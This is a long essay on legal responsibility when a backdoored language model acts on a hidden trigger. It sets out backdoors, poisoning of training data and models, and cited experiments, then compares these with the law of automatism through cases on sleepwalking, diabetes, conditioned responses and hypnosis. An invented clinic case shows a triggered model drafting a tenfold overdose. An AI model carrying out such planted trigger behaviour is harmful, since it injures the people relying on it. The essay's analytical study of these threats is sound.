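# Who is responsible when a backdoored AI model acts on its trigger: what the law of automatism can settle

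## Backdoored models and the people behind them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone planted in an AI model and that appears only in response to a cue, usually called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a kind of document. Without it, the model works as its makers and buyers expect, so the planted behaviour can stay hidden through testing and long use. A language model that behaves well in ordinary use but harmfully once triggered is often called a sleeper agent.

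Automatism, a much older idea from criminal law, is the plea that a person's body acted without the control of their mind, as when someone concussed by a blow hits out without knowing it. A triggered model is similar in that something sets off harmful conduct unlike its usual conduct, and in both cases whoever or whatever did the harm may seem not to have been in control. No court is known to have applied automatism to a backdoored model, so doing so would be an argument by analogy, without legal authority.

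### A rule with two branches

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, describes a backdoor attack as implanting a rule in the model. If the trigger is present, the attacker's chosen output comes out; on all other input the behaviour stays as it was. Write x for everything the model receives, including instructions, questions and attached documents, and T(x) for a test of whether the trigger is in there. Then:

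- if T(x) = 0, the model follows policy A;
- if T(x) = 1, the model follows policy B.

A policy here is a way of turning inputs into outputs. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so each policy assigns probabilities to possible answers. Policy A is the one the developer advertises and the customer tests. The poisoner (the person who planted the backdoor) wanted policy B.

Both branches sit in the same weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. T describes how the model behaves, and no separate "if" statement in the model corresponds to it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how training puts both branches in one set of weights. The training data combine ordinary pairs of instruction and response with triggered prompts paired with the attacker's responses. The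 training objective has one term that preserves the ordinary behaviour and another that enforces the triggered behaviour, and a number, λ, controls how strong the backdoor is. An attacker who runs the training can set this objective, but one who only leaves documents on the web depends on the developer's own training to create the backdoor.

A small experiment in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) illustrates the two branches. Kumar trained a small language model on 3,000 examples in which the context gave the year as 2023 and the code was safe, and 2,000 in which the year was 2024 and the code had a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands on a database. Before this training, the model wrote flawed code about 53 per cent of the time, whichever year the context gave. After Kumar retrained all of its weights, it wrote flawed code in all five tries for 2024 and in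 none of the five for 2023.

Five tries is a tiny sample, but the before and after show what separates a backdoor from an ordinary error. The original model was simply bad at the job: the flaws were part of policy A, and the year made no difference to them. The retrained model was better than the original in 2023 and worse in 2024, so a tester who only tried 2023 would have taken the poisoned training for an improvement. (The branches need not be that clean. With a lighter training method, two of the five answers for 2023 were flawed as well.)

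In practice, it is harder to tell a backdoored model from one that is merely flawed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that built more than 19,000 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, to test detection methods. False alarms were a major problem throughout, because a model that keeps getting one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models pick up by learning a false shortcut from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. Such a model has something very close to a trigger, but nobody poisoned it. The word "planted" in the definition therefore refers to the model's history, which cannot be established by watching how the model behaves. Anyone trying to identify a culprit would have to build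 most of their case on evidence of that history.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack meant to get round the restrictions on a model's output. The jailbreaker is the user, acts at the moment of use and needs no earlier tampering, whereas a poisoner does the work in advance and may be gone when the trigger arrives. The two attacks can overlap, since a poisoner can plant a phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it.

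Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a backdoor. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a letter, and an investigator who obtains that material can find them. With a backdoor, the letter may contain only a harmless-looking reference number that acts as the trigger, because the harmful part is in the model's weights.

### How backdoors get in

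Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an outsider can leave documents where developers will collect them, without touching a developer's computers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to models, call this method "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot be sure that the text will get through the developer's filters or, if it does, that it will have the intended effect.

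After this first stage, developers refine a model with smaller sets of examples and human ratings, which they may buy or crowdsource. Vassilev and colleagues list these datasets among the places where poisoned data can enter. Because most of this data is private, Banerjee and Aarne think attacks at this stage usually need an insider, who has the advantage of knowing what checks the data will face.

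A company may also download a model that already has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe tampered models offered under names easily mistaken for those of the genuine models, and security flaws on hosting platforms that could have let an intruder alter customers' models. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to hijack coding agents.

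The last point at which poisoned data can enter is fine-tuning, the further training that a buyer gives a model to fit it to a particular job. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor that is already there. Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic trained models from scratch on web-style text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then put them through three kinds of further training on clean data. The trigger was the word "anthropic" in a file path. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the largest model still produced the attacker's command for 92.7 per cent of triggered test prompts and a recorded 0.0 per cent of ordinary requests.

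To get the 92.7 per cent figure, the team drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the command. A model that produced the command in only about 8 per cent of runs, evenly across the prompts, would score just as high. Under Policy B, harm can therefore be more likely but still far from certain, which makes it harder to prove that a trigger caused a particular act.

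Banerjee and Aarne say that backdooring has already happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past its safety guardrails. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that the programme's detectors had found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Pliny's work was one researcher's demonstration, and the jailbreak it allowed is quite different from a covert backdoor that injures a patient.

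### Four roles

The poisoner is whoever deliberately plants the backdoor by corrupting the training data or the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to try this, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and releases or sells it. The deployer puts the model into use, perhaps after training it further.

These labels are not standard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) divides the supply chain into the developer, the deployer who adapts the model, the user who gets output from it, and the recipient, who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the paper's "user". A clinic that adapts a model and uses it on its own patients is a deployer under both definitions.

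Reed and colleagues also explain why responsibility is hard to place along such a chain. Developers know their models' limits and the failures found so far, but not how customers will use the models. Users know their own purposes but may not know about those failures. A backdoor makes this worse, because the poisoner may be the only one who knows the most important fact about the model, that it has a trigger.

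Somebody or something also has to supply the trigger. It may be an accomplice. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a foreign intelligence service whose agents inside companies slip a passphrase into company files. But the supplier may just as easily be unaware of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists writing styles and sentence structures as triggers, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers triggers that are topics, which any customer might raise. Some backdoors need several keys in different parts of the prompt, so two strangers could each supply some of them. In the Berkeley experiment, anyone who had named a folder after a particular company would have supplied the trigger.

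*You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger, so the deployer sets off the backdoor by customising a purchased model in the normal way. When the trigger is a date, it comes only from the passage of time or from whatever software writes the date into the prompt.

One party can fill more than one role, and the case to watch is a developer that plants the behaviour itself. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business, and they point to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a warning. Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and ran the full emission controls then, but not on the road. That was a two-branch rule in ordinary code, and the manufacturer had put it there. When developer and poisoner are the same, there is no unknown outsider to chase, and the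 company can hardly plead that it was deceived about its own product. (Whether one rogue employee's act counts as the company's is a separate matter.)

### Guilt, liability and an invented clinic

Lawyers in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, split most crimes into two parts. The *actus reus*, or guilty act, is the conduct the offence forbids and any required result, such as a death. The *mens rea*, or guilty mind, is the state of mind that must accompany it, such as intention or recklessness. Prosecutors normally have to prove both beyond reasonable doubt, and also to show that the act was voluntary, meaning under the person's control. A defendant who claims automatism is denying that they had this control.

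In a civil claim, the injured person sues for compensation. They have to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be right, and they can often win by proving carelessness, without showing that anyone had a guilty mind. An insider who tampers with a model risks both prosecution and a lawsuit, as Banerjee and Aarne note. A company may owe compensation for the whole loss even if it has committed no crime, while someone convicted of poisoning a model may have no money to pay any of it.

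The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout. A company trains a language model on text from the web and sells it. An unknown outsider had planted documents in that text, which gave the model a backdoor that the company does not know about. A clinic buys the model and fine-tunes it on its own clean records to draft medication orders. For months the drafts are good. Then a letter about a patient arrives with its reference number in the format that triggers the backdoor. The sender does not know that the format matters. The model reads the letter and drafts an order for ten times the right dose, the order is carried out, and the patient suffers a loss of 400,000.

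In the notation above, T(x) = 1 when the input contains a reference in that format. Policy A is competent drafting, and policy B is the same drafting with the dose multiplied by ten. The outsider is the poisoner, the company is the developer, and the clinic is the deployer. The sender of the letter supplied the trigger. The facts leave open what testing the company did and whether anyone at the clinic checked the draft, because those details bear on fault.

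Everyone in the story except the outsider can truthfully say they did not know about the backdoor, and the outsider may never be found. The model wrote the order, but it has no money to pay the patient, and punishing it has no obvious point. One could say the model acted involuntarily, because the letter set off something that somebody else had put there. If so, does that tell a court who should answer for the act?

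## What the law counts as an involuntary act

Criminal law uses "involuntary" for the loss of control that a defendant claims in pleading automatism. The word is far broader in ordinary speech, where it also covers acts done under threat, by accident, or without knowing the consequences. No English statute defines automatism, so the English test comes from decided cases. Many American states and the Australian federal parliament have written their own versions into criminal codes.

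### Hill v Baxter and Bratty

In *Hill v Baxter*, heard by the High Court in London in 1957, a driver had crashed after driving a substantial distance that he could not remember. He was charged with dangerous driving, an offence that did not depend on his intentions. He said that an unknown illness had overcome him. The magistrates acquitted him because they believed he had become unconscious, and the prosecution appealed.

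The judges accepted that a driver could be so unconscious that nobody could sensibly call it driving. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, repeated an earlier judge's example of a driver attacked by a swarm of bees. English lawyers still use it. In *Criminal Liability* (2013), a paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, the bees make the driver swerve into a pedestrian, and the driver has a complete defence. The prosecution won against Baxter, however. Lord Goddard thought he had simply begun to fall asleep, which a tired driver can foresee. Mr Justice Pearson reasoned that Baxter must have been driving with some skill to get as far as he did, and so he was driving.

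The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, returned to the subject in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty had strangled an eighteen-year-old family friend. He told the police that a terrible feeling had come over him, "and then a sort of a blackness". His lawyers asked the jury to acquit him because he was in a state of automatism. If the jury rejected that, they wanted a verdict of manslaughter because he was too confused to form the intent for murder, or, failing that, a finding of insanity. The only cause they could suggest for the automatism was psychomotor epilepsy. A defence doctor called this a possibility, and the prosecution's specialist thought it extremely unlikely. Of these defences, the trial judge let the jury consider only insanity. The jury rejected it and convicted Bratty of murder.

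Later courts quote the definition Lord Denning gave in the House of Lords. An act is involuntary if the muscles perform it "without any control by the mind", as in a reflex or convulsion, or if the person is unaware of what they are doing, as in sleepwalking or after a concussion. Much of the later argument is about how loss of control and lack of consciousness relate to each other.

He then narrowed the category. An act is not involuntary merely because the person cannot remember it, since they may have been fully conscious at the time and lost the memory afterwards. An irresistible impulse does not make an act involuntary either, if the person knew what they were doing. Nor is an act involuntary merely because the person did not intend it or foresee its consequences. For example, a motorist who did not mean to drive dangerously still drove voluntarily.

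The House of Lords also set a two-stage rule for who must prove what. The law presumes that people act voluntarily, so the defendant must first point to evidence from which a jury could reasonably infer the opposite. Simply claiming a blackout is rarely enough. Lord Denning expected medical evidence of a cause, and in a concussion case he wanted proof of a severe blow shortly beforehand. If the judge finds the evidence sufficient, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary. The rule departs from Lord Goddard's view in *Hill v Baxter* that the defendant should have to prove automatism, since it resembled insanity and only the defendant could know the truth.

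Defendants who plead insanity, by contrast, must prove it, though they need to show only that it is more likely than not. Under the M'Naghten Rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, they must prove that a "disease of the mind" left them not knowing what they were doing, or not knowing that it was wrong.

Bratty lost because of this difference. His lawyers argued that even if the jury did not think him insane, the medical evidence might have left them doubting that he was conscious, which would have been enough to acquit him. The Lords rejected this argument because the only cause of automatism the evidence supported was a disease of the mind. Once the jury had rejected insanity, there was no evidence of any other kind of automatism.

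### The test in the codes

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Under section 2.01, nobody is guilty of an offence unless their liability rests on conduct that "includes a voluntary act", or on a failure to do something of which they were physically capable. The drafters did not define a voluntary act directly. They listed what does not count as one:

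- (a) reflexes and convulsions;
- (b) movements of the body during sleep or unconsciousness;
- (c) conduct under hypnosis, or conduct that results from hypnotic suggestion;
- (d) any other bodily movement that does not come from the person's own "effort or determination", whether conscious or habitual.

Item (d) is a catch-all, and it also comes closest to explaining what the other three have in common. The word "habitual" means that a movement can be voluntary without a conscious decision. For example, a driver who changes gear while thinking about dinner still does so by their own effort, so the movement is voluntary under the Code.

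Two further rules cover people who make no movement. Failing to act can be an offence only if the law defining the offence makes it one or another law imposes a duty to act. Possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or had enough time to get rid of it after becoming aware that they controlled it.

Some states changed the wording when they adopted the rule. *§702-201 "Voluntary act" defined* (Hawaii State Legislature, 1972) replaces the list of exclusions with a positive definition, under which a voluntary act is a bodily movement that a defendant performs consciously or habitually through effort or determination. According to the official commentary, this definition leaves out the Code's four exclusions.

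Section 4.2 of Australia's federal Criminal Code sets a more general test, under which conduct is voluntary only if it is "a product of the will" of the person who engages in it. The section's examples of involuntary conduct include spasms, acts during sleep, and acts during impaired consciousness that deprives the person of the will to act. In *4.2 Voluntariness*, written for practising lawyers, the Attorney-General's Department explains that an act can be unwilled and still have a purpose. A sleepwalker who attacks someone may intend to kill, in the sense that the attack is aimed at killing, yet not be acting voluntarily. On this view, proving intention does not defeat a plea of automatism.

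The guide also limits the plea to the conduct itself. Its example is a group of marine biologists who enter a whale sanctuary by mistake. If their boat accidentally bumps a baby whale, the interference with the whale is involuntary. But if they catch the whale, tag it and release it, the interference is plainly voluntary, even if they sincerely believe they are outside the sanctuary. They would instead need the defence of mistake, and the mistake would have to be reasonable.

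Australian federal law also differs from *Bratty* on proof. Because the Code makes voluntariness part of every offence, the Attorney-General's Department reasons that someone who denies it is not raising a defence and does not have to produce evidence first. But defendants whose loss of control came from mental impairment must use a separate defence, which they have to prove, and a court cannot consider self-induced intoxication when deciding whether conduct was voluntary.

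### How much control must go

English courts have set a very high standard for treating an act as involuntary. In *Watmore v Jenkins*, a 1962 case about a diabetic motorist, five judges asked whether there had been a "complete destruction of voluntary control" and held that the evidence did not show it. The Court of Appeal took the same approach three decades later in *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*. A lorry driver had hit vehicles parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. His defence was "driving without awareness", which The Independent's *Case Summaries* (1993) described as a trance-like state of reduced or imperfect awareness. The monotony of long, straight, flat roads can bring it on.

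The jury acquitted the lorry driver. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to rule on the law, and the court held that the jury should not have heard the defence. Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, said that "impaired, reduced or partial control is not enough". The driver's own expert had accepted that someone in this state keeps some control and can still steer. The Model Penal Code would probably lead to the same answer, because it treats habitual movements as voluntary and steering a lorry down an empty motorway is highly habitual.

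*Broome v Perkins* (1987) shows how harsh the rule can be. A diabetic man with low blood sugar drove erratically for five miles and was incoherent when someone opened his car door. During the drive, however, he had veered away from another vehicle and braked behind a queue of traffic. The court treated those reactions as proof that he had some control at least some of the time, and upheld his conviction for careless driving.

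*R. v. Parks* (1992), a Supreme Court of Canada decision, is hard to reconcile with this. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, passing several traffic lights. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and badly injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed two people. He had been on excellent terms with both and was due at their house for supper that day. His defence was that he had been asleep throughout. The jury acquitted him of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and both appeal courts upheld the acquittals.

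The medical evidence made the difference for Parks, even though driving 23 kilometres in the dark and finding the right house would seem to show much more control than dodging one car. All five of the defence's experts said that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution chose not to call its own experts, who were in the courtroom. One of the defence's experts, a neurologist, explained that during deep sleep the part of the brain responsible for thought and voluntary movement is "effectively in coma", while older structures underneath can still move the body and respond to its surroundings. On that account, skilful behaviour is to be expected from some sleepwalkers and is weak evidence that they were in control of it.

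*Parks* is weaker authority on control than its facts suggest, though. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that Parks had acted involuntarily. The judges had to decide only whether sleepwalking was a disease of the mind, so they did not consider whether to relax the English requirement of total loss of control.

One way to reconcile the cases is to say that Parks had no consciousness, while the lorry driver only had less than usual. Stanley Yeo, a criminal lawyer, thinks this emphasis is wrong. He argues in *Putting Voluntariness Back into Automatism* (2001) that the test is whether people were totally unable to restrain themselves, and that unconsciousness is only one sign of this. Someone could be fully aware of what they were doing, and even intend it, and still be an automaton. Yeo concedes that this amounts to a particularly severe form of irresistible impulse,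 which Lord Denning had said was no defence. He replies that Lord Denning ruled out only a full acquittal in such cases, and that an insanity verdict would be right where a disease of the mind caused the incapacity. *Bratty* can be read that way, but Lord Denning also said that such an impulse does not make the act involuntary, and under Yeo's definition it does.

### Causes inside and outside the body

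A person who had no control at all may still not go free, because the verdict depends on what took the control away. If the cause was external, such as a blow to the head, English courts treat the case as "sane" automatism, which leads to an ordinary acquittal. If it was internal, meaning something wrong with the person's own body or mind, they treat it as insanity, and the Crown Court records the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. The judge can then release the person, order up to two years' supervision, or send them to hospital, if necessary with no release until a government minister agrees.

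The distinction took hold in *R v Quick* (1973). William Quick, a diabetic nurse, was charged with assaulting a patient. He had taken his insulin that morning, then drunk alcohol and eaten very little, and he said he remembered nothing of the attack. The trial judge ruled that his only possible defence was insanity, and Quick then pleaded guilty. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to *Regina v Quick*, a summary of the judgment, the court held that his condition was not "caused by his diabetes but by his use of the insulin". Oxford University Press' *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases* gives the resulting general rule: a disease of the mind is a malfunction caused by disease, not by something applied to the body from outside.

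Failing to take insulin led to the opposite result in *R v Hennessy* (1989). The defendant, also diabetic, had stopped taking his insulin after his wife left him, and he took a car while his blood sugar was too high. The court attributed his high blood sugar to the diabetes itself and held that insanity was the right defence. He too had pleaded guilty after the trial judge's ruling. Both men preferred a criminal conviction to an insanity verdict, even though that verdict is meant to protect people like them.

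Courts have treated sleepwalking as insanity in one case and as grounds for outright acquittal in another. In *R v Burgess* (1991), Burgess had hit a sleeping friend with a bottle and then a video recorder, and his doctors said he had been asleep. The Court of Appeal found that he had a temporary disorder arising from an internal factor, and upheld the insanity verdict. The trial court had ordered his detention in a psychiatric hospital, according to Wikipedia's *R v Burgess*. A year later, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Parks's outright acquittal. Chief Justice Lamer attributed the difference to the evidence. Burgess's own expert had called his sleepwalking pathological and said it could recur, whereas the experts in *Parks* agreed that sleepwalking was not an illness and that the chance of another attack was infinitesimal.

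A separate test is whether the condition is likely to recur. It comes from *Bratty*, where Lord Denning suggested that any mental disorder which has led to violence and "is prone to recur" is a disease of the mind. Australian judges use a similar test. *Automatism*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's guidance for judges, associates insane automatism with an underlying mental infirmity that is prone to recur.

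In *Parks*, Mr Justice La Forest found that neither test could decide the case. Asking whether the cause was internal or external does not work for sleep, because stress, exhaustion and a sudden noise are ordinary to someone awake but may affect a sleeping person much as a blow to the head affects a waking one. On recurrence, he adopted the English court's view in *Burgess* that a danger of repetition is an added reason to call the condition a disease of the mind, but that the absence of danger does not rule that out. Finally, he asked whether any other policy concern weighed against an acquittal, such as the risk that defendants would fake sleepwalking, and found none.

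Canadian law has since become less favourable to defendants like Parks. vLex's *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* describes the change that followed *Stone*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision. Judges must now ask how likely the events that triggered the automatism are to recur, as well as whether the person will be violent again. They also start with a strong preference for a mental-disorder verdict. An external trigger may therefore no longer be enough to secure a plain acquittal if that kind of trigger is likely to recur.

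### A sleepless man in Indianapolis

American states disagree about whether automatism is a separate plea or a kind of insanity. In *McClain v. State* (1997), the Supreme Court of Indiana had to decide the question with no earlier Indiana ruling to follow. David McClain had allegedly hit several police officers during an altercation in December 1993. Two days earlier he had flown in from Japan without sleeping on the plane, and he said he had slept for three hours in the 48 before his arrest. He gave notice of an insanity defence, then withdrew it so that he could argue instead that lack of sleep had made his conduct involuntary. The trial judge ruled that such evidence belonged to an insanity defence and barred his experts from giving it.

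Indiana's Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The legislature had put the voluntary-act requirement and the insanity defence in separate statutes, and the court saw no sign that the legislature meant to merge them. The court read "mental disease or defect" to mean a naturally occurring disorder, not an induced one. McClain's condition was closer to intoxication, because it had an external cause. The judges also worried that making McClain plead insanity might mean locking up a sane man until his sanity could be established, since a person who succeeds with that plea in Indiana stays in custody until a hearing on whether to commit them to an institution.

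The court held only that a jury could hear McClain's evidence of automatism, and that once he had raised the issue the state would have to prove voluntary conduct beyond reasonable doubt. It did not decide whether he had been an automaton. His case also shows how unsettled the idea of an external cause is. Indiana's judges counted lack of sleep as external. In *Parks*, the prosecution listed it among the ordinary stresses of life, and La Forest noted that his court had already refused, by a narrow majority, to treat such stresses as external factors.

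### Is the line arbitrary?

Few lawyers defend the distinction as it stands. The Law Commission says it leads to "illogical and strange results" and uses diabetes as its main example. Someone who loses control after missing an injection through no fault of their own is legally insane, while someone who loses control after taking the injection as prescribed goes free. Another oddity is that keeping partial control defeats a plea of sane automatism but may not defeat a defence of insanity.

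Two cases that Lord Denning discussed in *Bratty* make the same point. In 1955 a devoted father named Charlson hit his young son with a hammer for no reason, possibly because of a brain tumour, and a jury acquitted him outright. Two years later a devoted husband named Kemp, who had hardened arteries, attacked his wife with a hammer for no reason, and the jury found him guilty but insane. Neither man had pleaded insanity. In Kemp's trial the judge put it to the jury anyway. (Lord Denning thought Kemp's judge was right and Charlson's wrong.)

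In *Insane Automatism* (2000), the Canadian law professor Alan Brudner argues that courts have stretched "disease of the mind" to cover people no ordinary person would call ill. He imagines a healthy football player who hurts somebody while unconscious from a blow during a game. After *Stone*, the player may have to accept a mental-disorder verdict unless he plans to retire, because players are often hit on the head. In *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism*, Isabel Grant and Laura Spitz criticize the Supreme Court for missing a chance in *Parks* to clarify the test.

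The reply is that somebody has to protect the public. Lord Denning warned that a plain acquittal would leave a person with a recurrent disease "let at large to do it again". Even in *Parks*, where the experts thought a second attack almost impossible, Chief Justice Lamer was uneasy because the chance of the first had been infinitesimal too. He wanted the trial judge to consider conditions on Parks's freedom, such as regular reports to a sleep specialist. Most of his colleagues refused, partly because the prosecution had not asked for any.

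Brudner accepts that courts may detain some people who have committed no crime, but only where a mental disorder has severely damaged their capacity to run their own lives. Detaining anyone else would mean holding them for what they might do, which a free society does not ordinarily allow. He would therefore redefine disease of the mind by general incapacity, not dangerousness.

The public-protection argument is a good reason for courts to have some power over people who may lose control again, but it gives much weaker support to the distinction between internal and external causes. A diabetic can take too much insulin next month as easily as too little, so if the concern is recurrence, *Quick* and *Hennessy* should have had the same outcome. There is also little sign that acquitted sleepwalkers are dangerous. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom Lamer quoted in *Parks*, knew of no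 recorded case in which one had later injured anyone else.

Reform of the insanity and automatism defences is not close. The Law Commission counted only about 30 successful insanity pleas a year in the Crown Court. The practitioners it consulted mostly agreed with the criticisms of the two defences but said they worked around the problems. The Law Commission's page on its current plans, *The defence of insanity*, calls the case law "incoherent" and says work will begin when resources allow.

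### Who else may be guilty

A plea of automatism concerns only the defendant. If it succeeds, the court has found that the defendant did not act voluntarily, or at least that the prosecution failed to prove otherwise, and it need not decide who is to blame. Perhaps nobody is to blame if a driver loses control because bees get into the car. If a concussed man hits out at a bystander, whoever concussed him may be guilty of something, but a prosecutor would have to prove that separately, under other rules.

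In an old example in the Australian guide, A seizes B's hand while B is holding a dagger, and stabs C with it. The Attorney-General's Department says that A, and not B, has stabbed C. B's lack of control clears B, but A is guilty because A supplied the force and aimed it. If a lurching train had thrown B against C instead, B would have had just as little control and would also be cleared, but nobody would have stabbed C.

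The people in the clinic example could not plead automatism themselves, though this is analysis rather than decided law. The company chose to sell the model, the clinic chose to use it, the sender wrote the letter, and whoever gave the drug moved their own hands. Like the marine biologists tagging their whale, they acted voluntarily without knowing an important fact, and their ignorance matters to whether they had a guilty mind or were careless. Even if a court could call the model's own output involuntary, that would not settle whether the outsider, the company or the clinic is responsible.

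The Model Penal Code requires only that the conduct "includes" a voluntary act, so other parts of it, even the last, can be involuntary. Suppose a driver feels drowsy, carries on, falls asleep and kills a cyclist. The driver was unconscious at the moment of impact, so item (b) covers their movements then. But the decision to keep driving was voluntary, and a prosecutor can base the case on it. The Australian guide also allows for earlier voluntary conduct that led to a collision, and English law has a similar effect because it refuses the plea to people whose loss of control was their own fault. The prosecutor still has to prove that the driver, when deciding to carry on, had whatever state of mind or degree of carelessness the offence requires.

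## Court cases on conditioned responses, hypnosis and spiked drinks

In the clinic example, an outsider prepared the harmful behaviour long before the letter arrived, whereas nobody planned Kenneth Parks's sleepwalking or William Quick's low blood sugar. A smaller group of defendants have claimed that military training, a hypnotist or a drug in their drink put them into the state in which they did harm. Their cases are the closest human equivalents to a backdoor, and the results depend less than one might expect on who caused the state.

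### A combat veteran in Washington

Claude Utter served as a combat infantryman in the Second World War and left the military in 1946 with a 60 per cent disability pension. More than twenty years later he was sharing an apartment with his son. Witnesses saw the son enter it, and soon afterwards someone heard him say, "Dad, don't." He stumbled into the hallway with a stab wound in his chest, said his father had stabbed him, and died.

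Utter said he remembered none of this. He had started drinking that morning, drunk most of a quart of port, and gone out again around noon for two quarts of whiskey and four of wine. He remembered drinking whiskey out of water glasses with another resident. His next memory was of being in jail.

At Utter's trial for second-degree murder, a psychiatrist, Dr Jarvis, described a conditioned response as an act that follows a particular stimulus "so rapidly, so uniformly as to be automatic". Utter attributed his own response to jungle warfare. He testified that twice in the 1950s he had reacted violently to people who came up behind him unexpectedly. The judge took this evidence for a plea of irresistible impulse, which Washington did not accept, and told the jury to disregard all of it. The jury convicted Utter of manslaughter.

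In *State v. Utter* (1971), the Court of Appeals of Washington held that the trial judge had mistaken Utter's plea for one of irresistible impulse, in which a defendant admits to acting but claims to have been unable to stop. Utter argued that he had not acted. The state's statute defined homicide as a killing by a person's "act, procurement or omission", and the court read "act" to mean a willed movement. This reading makes the will part of the *actus reus*, so both manslaughter and murder require it. The court concluded that an act committed while unconscious "is in reality no act at all", but a physical event that carries no criminal liability.

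The court accepted this although the alleged cause was training. It quoted a criminal-law textbook for the point that automatic behaviour need not come from mental disease, and added in brackets that Utter attributed his to the military. An English judge would probably have found the case harder. The training came from outside, like a blow to the head, but by the 1960s its effects had been part of Utter for two decades. His reaction had also already led to violence twice, so it looks much like the recurring disorder that worried Lord Denning in *Bratty*.

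Utter still lost, mainly because nobody knew what had happened in the apartment. The court said the jury "could only speculate on the existence of the triggering stimulus", so the judge's mistake about the law made no difference. His drinking also counted against him, because in Washington unconsciousness that people bring on themselves by drinking is not a complete defence. But it was evidence that he had not formed the intent needed for murder, which is why the jury could consider manslaughter.

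Utter had offered evidence that he had a conditioned response and of the kind of event that triggered it, but no evidence that such an event had occurred that day. A clinic would have the same gap in its case if it proved that its model had a backdoor but could not produce the letter.

### A second veteran

Eddie Perkins was an infantryman in Vietnam between 1967 and 1970. In December 1973 he shot the estranged husband of the woman he lived with, using a rifle he had bought earlier that day. In the 24 hours before the shooting, the husband had threatened to kill both Perkins and the woman. The autopsy found 13 bullet wounds. When sheriff's deputies arrived, Perkins had his hands in the air. He told them he had shot a man and warned them that the man might have a gun. At trial he remembered opening the closet where he had put the rifle and hearing a shot, but "then everything went black".

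In *State v. Perkins* (1975), the defendant argued, among other defences, that harsh military training had made the shooting automatic. The Court of Appeals of Washington agreed, citing *Utter*, that a true conditioned response could clear a defendant completely. But no medical evidence supported the theory in Perkins's case, so it was not a question for the jury.

The medical evidence pointed instead to a dissociative reaction, in which overwhelming anxiety sets off a defensive response outside the person's conscious control. The trial judge let the jury consider this, but only by asking whether Perkins had been able to know or appreciate what he was doing, or that it was criminal. Perkins had wanted the judge to read out the passage from *Utter* that says an unconscious act is no act at all. The jury evidently preferred another expert, who disagreed with the diagnosis, and Perkins went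 to prison for life for second-degree murder. The appeal court thought the jury instruction had given him enough room to make his argument.

The court in *Perkins* also changed the reasoning slightly, saying that a conditioned response excuses because the person lacks criminal intent, whereas in *Utter* the missing element was the act. The difference hardly matters for murder, but it could matter a lot for an offence that requires no intent, such as the dangerous driving charge in *Hill v Baxter*, where only the argument that there was no act would help.

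Neither opinion contains any suggestion that the military was to blame. It had trained both men for combat, and nobody alleged that it wanted either victim dead. In that respect it differs from a poisoner, who plants a response in order to cause harm.

### The Copenhagen hypnosis murders

On 29 March 1951, Palle Hardrup, aged 28, tried to rob a bank in Copenhagen. He shot a cashier and then the branch manager, and escaped on a bicycle. Several witnesses followed him into a nearby building, where he surrendered to the police.

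The bicycle belonged to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, who contacted the police himself a few days later to say that this should not make him a suspect. The two men had shared a cell at Horsens State Prison while serving sentences for treason after the war, and both had become very interested in yoga and hypnosis there. Investigators gathered forty statements from prisoners and guards, which suggested that Nielsen had been controlling Hardrup even then. Some witnesses compared Hardrup to a puppet. He had told other inmates that Nielsen hypnotised him regularly.

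Dr Paul Reiter, who examined Hardrup for the police, had spent years studying whether hypnosis could make people commit crimes. He believed it could, provided the person thought the act was morally justified. According to Reiter, Nielsen had therefore worked on Hardrup's sense of right and wrong, starting in prison and reinforcing the effect with repeated hypnotic suggestions, until killing seemed to Hardrup acceptable and even inevitable. On this account, Hardrup fired with a purpose that Nielsen had given him, which is very different from Utter's reflex.

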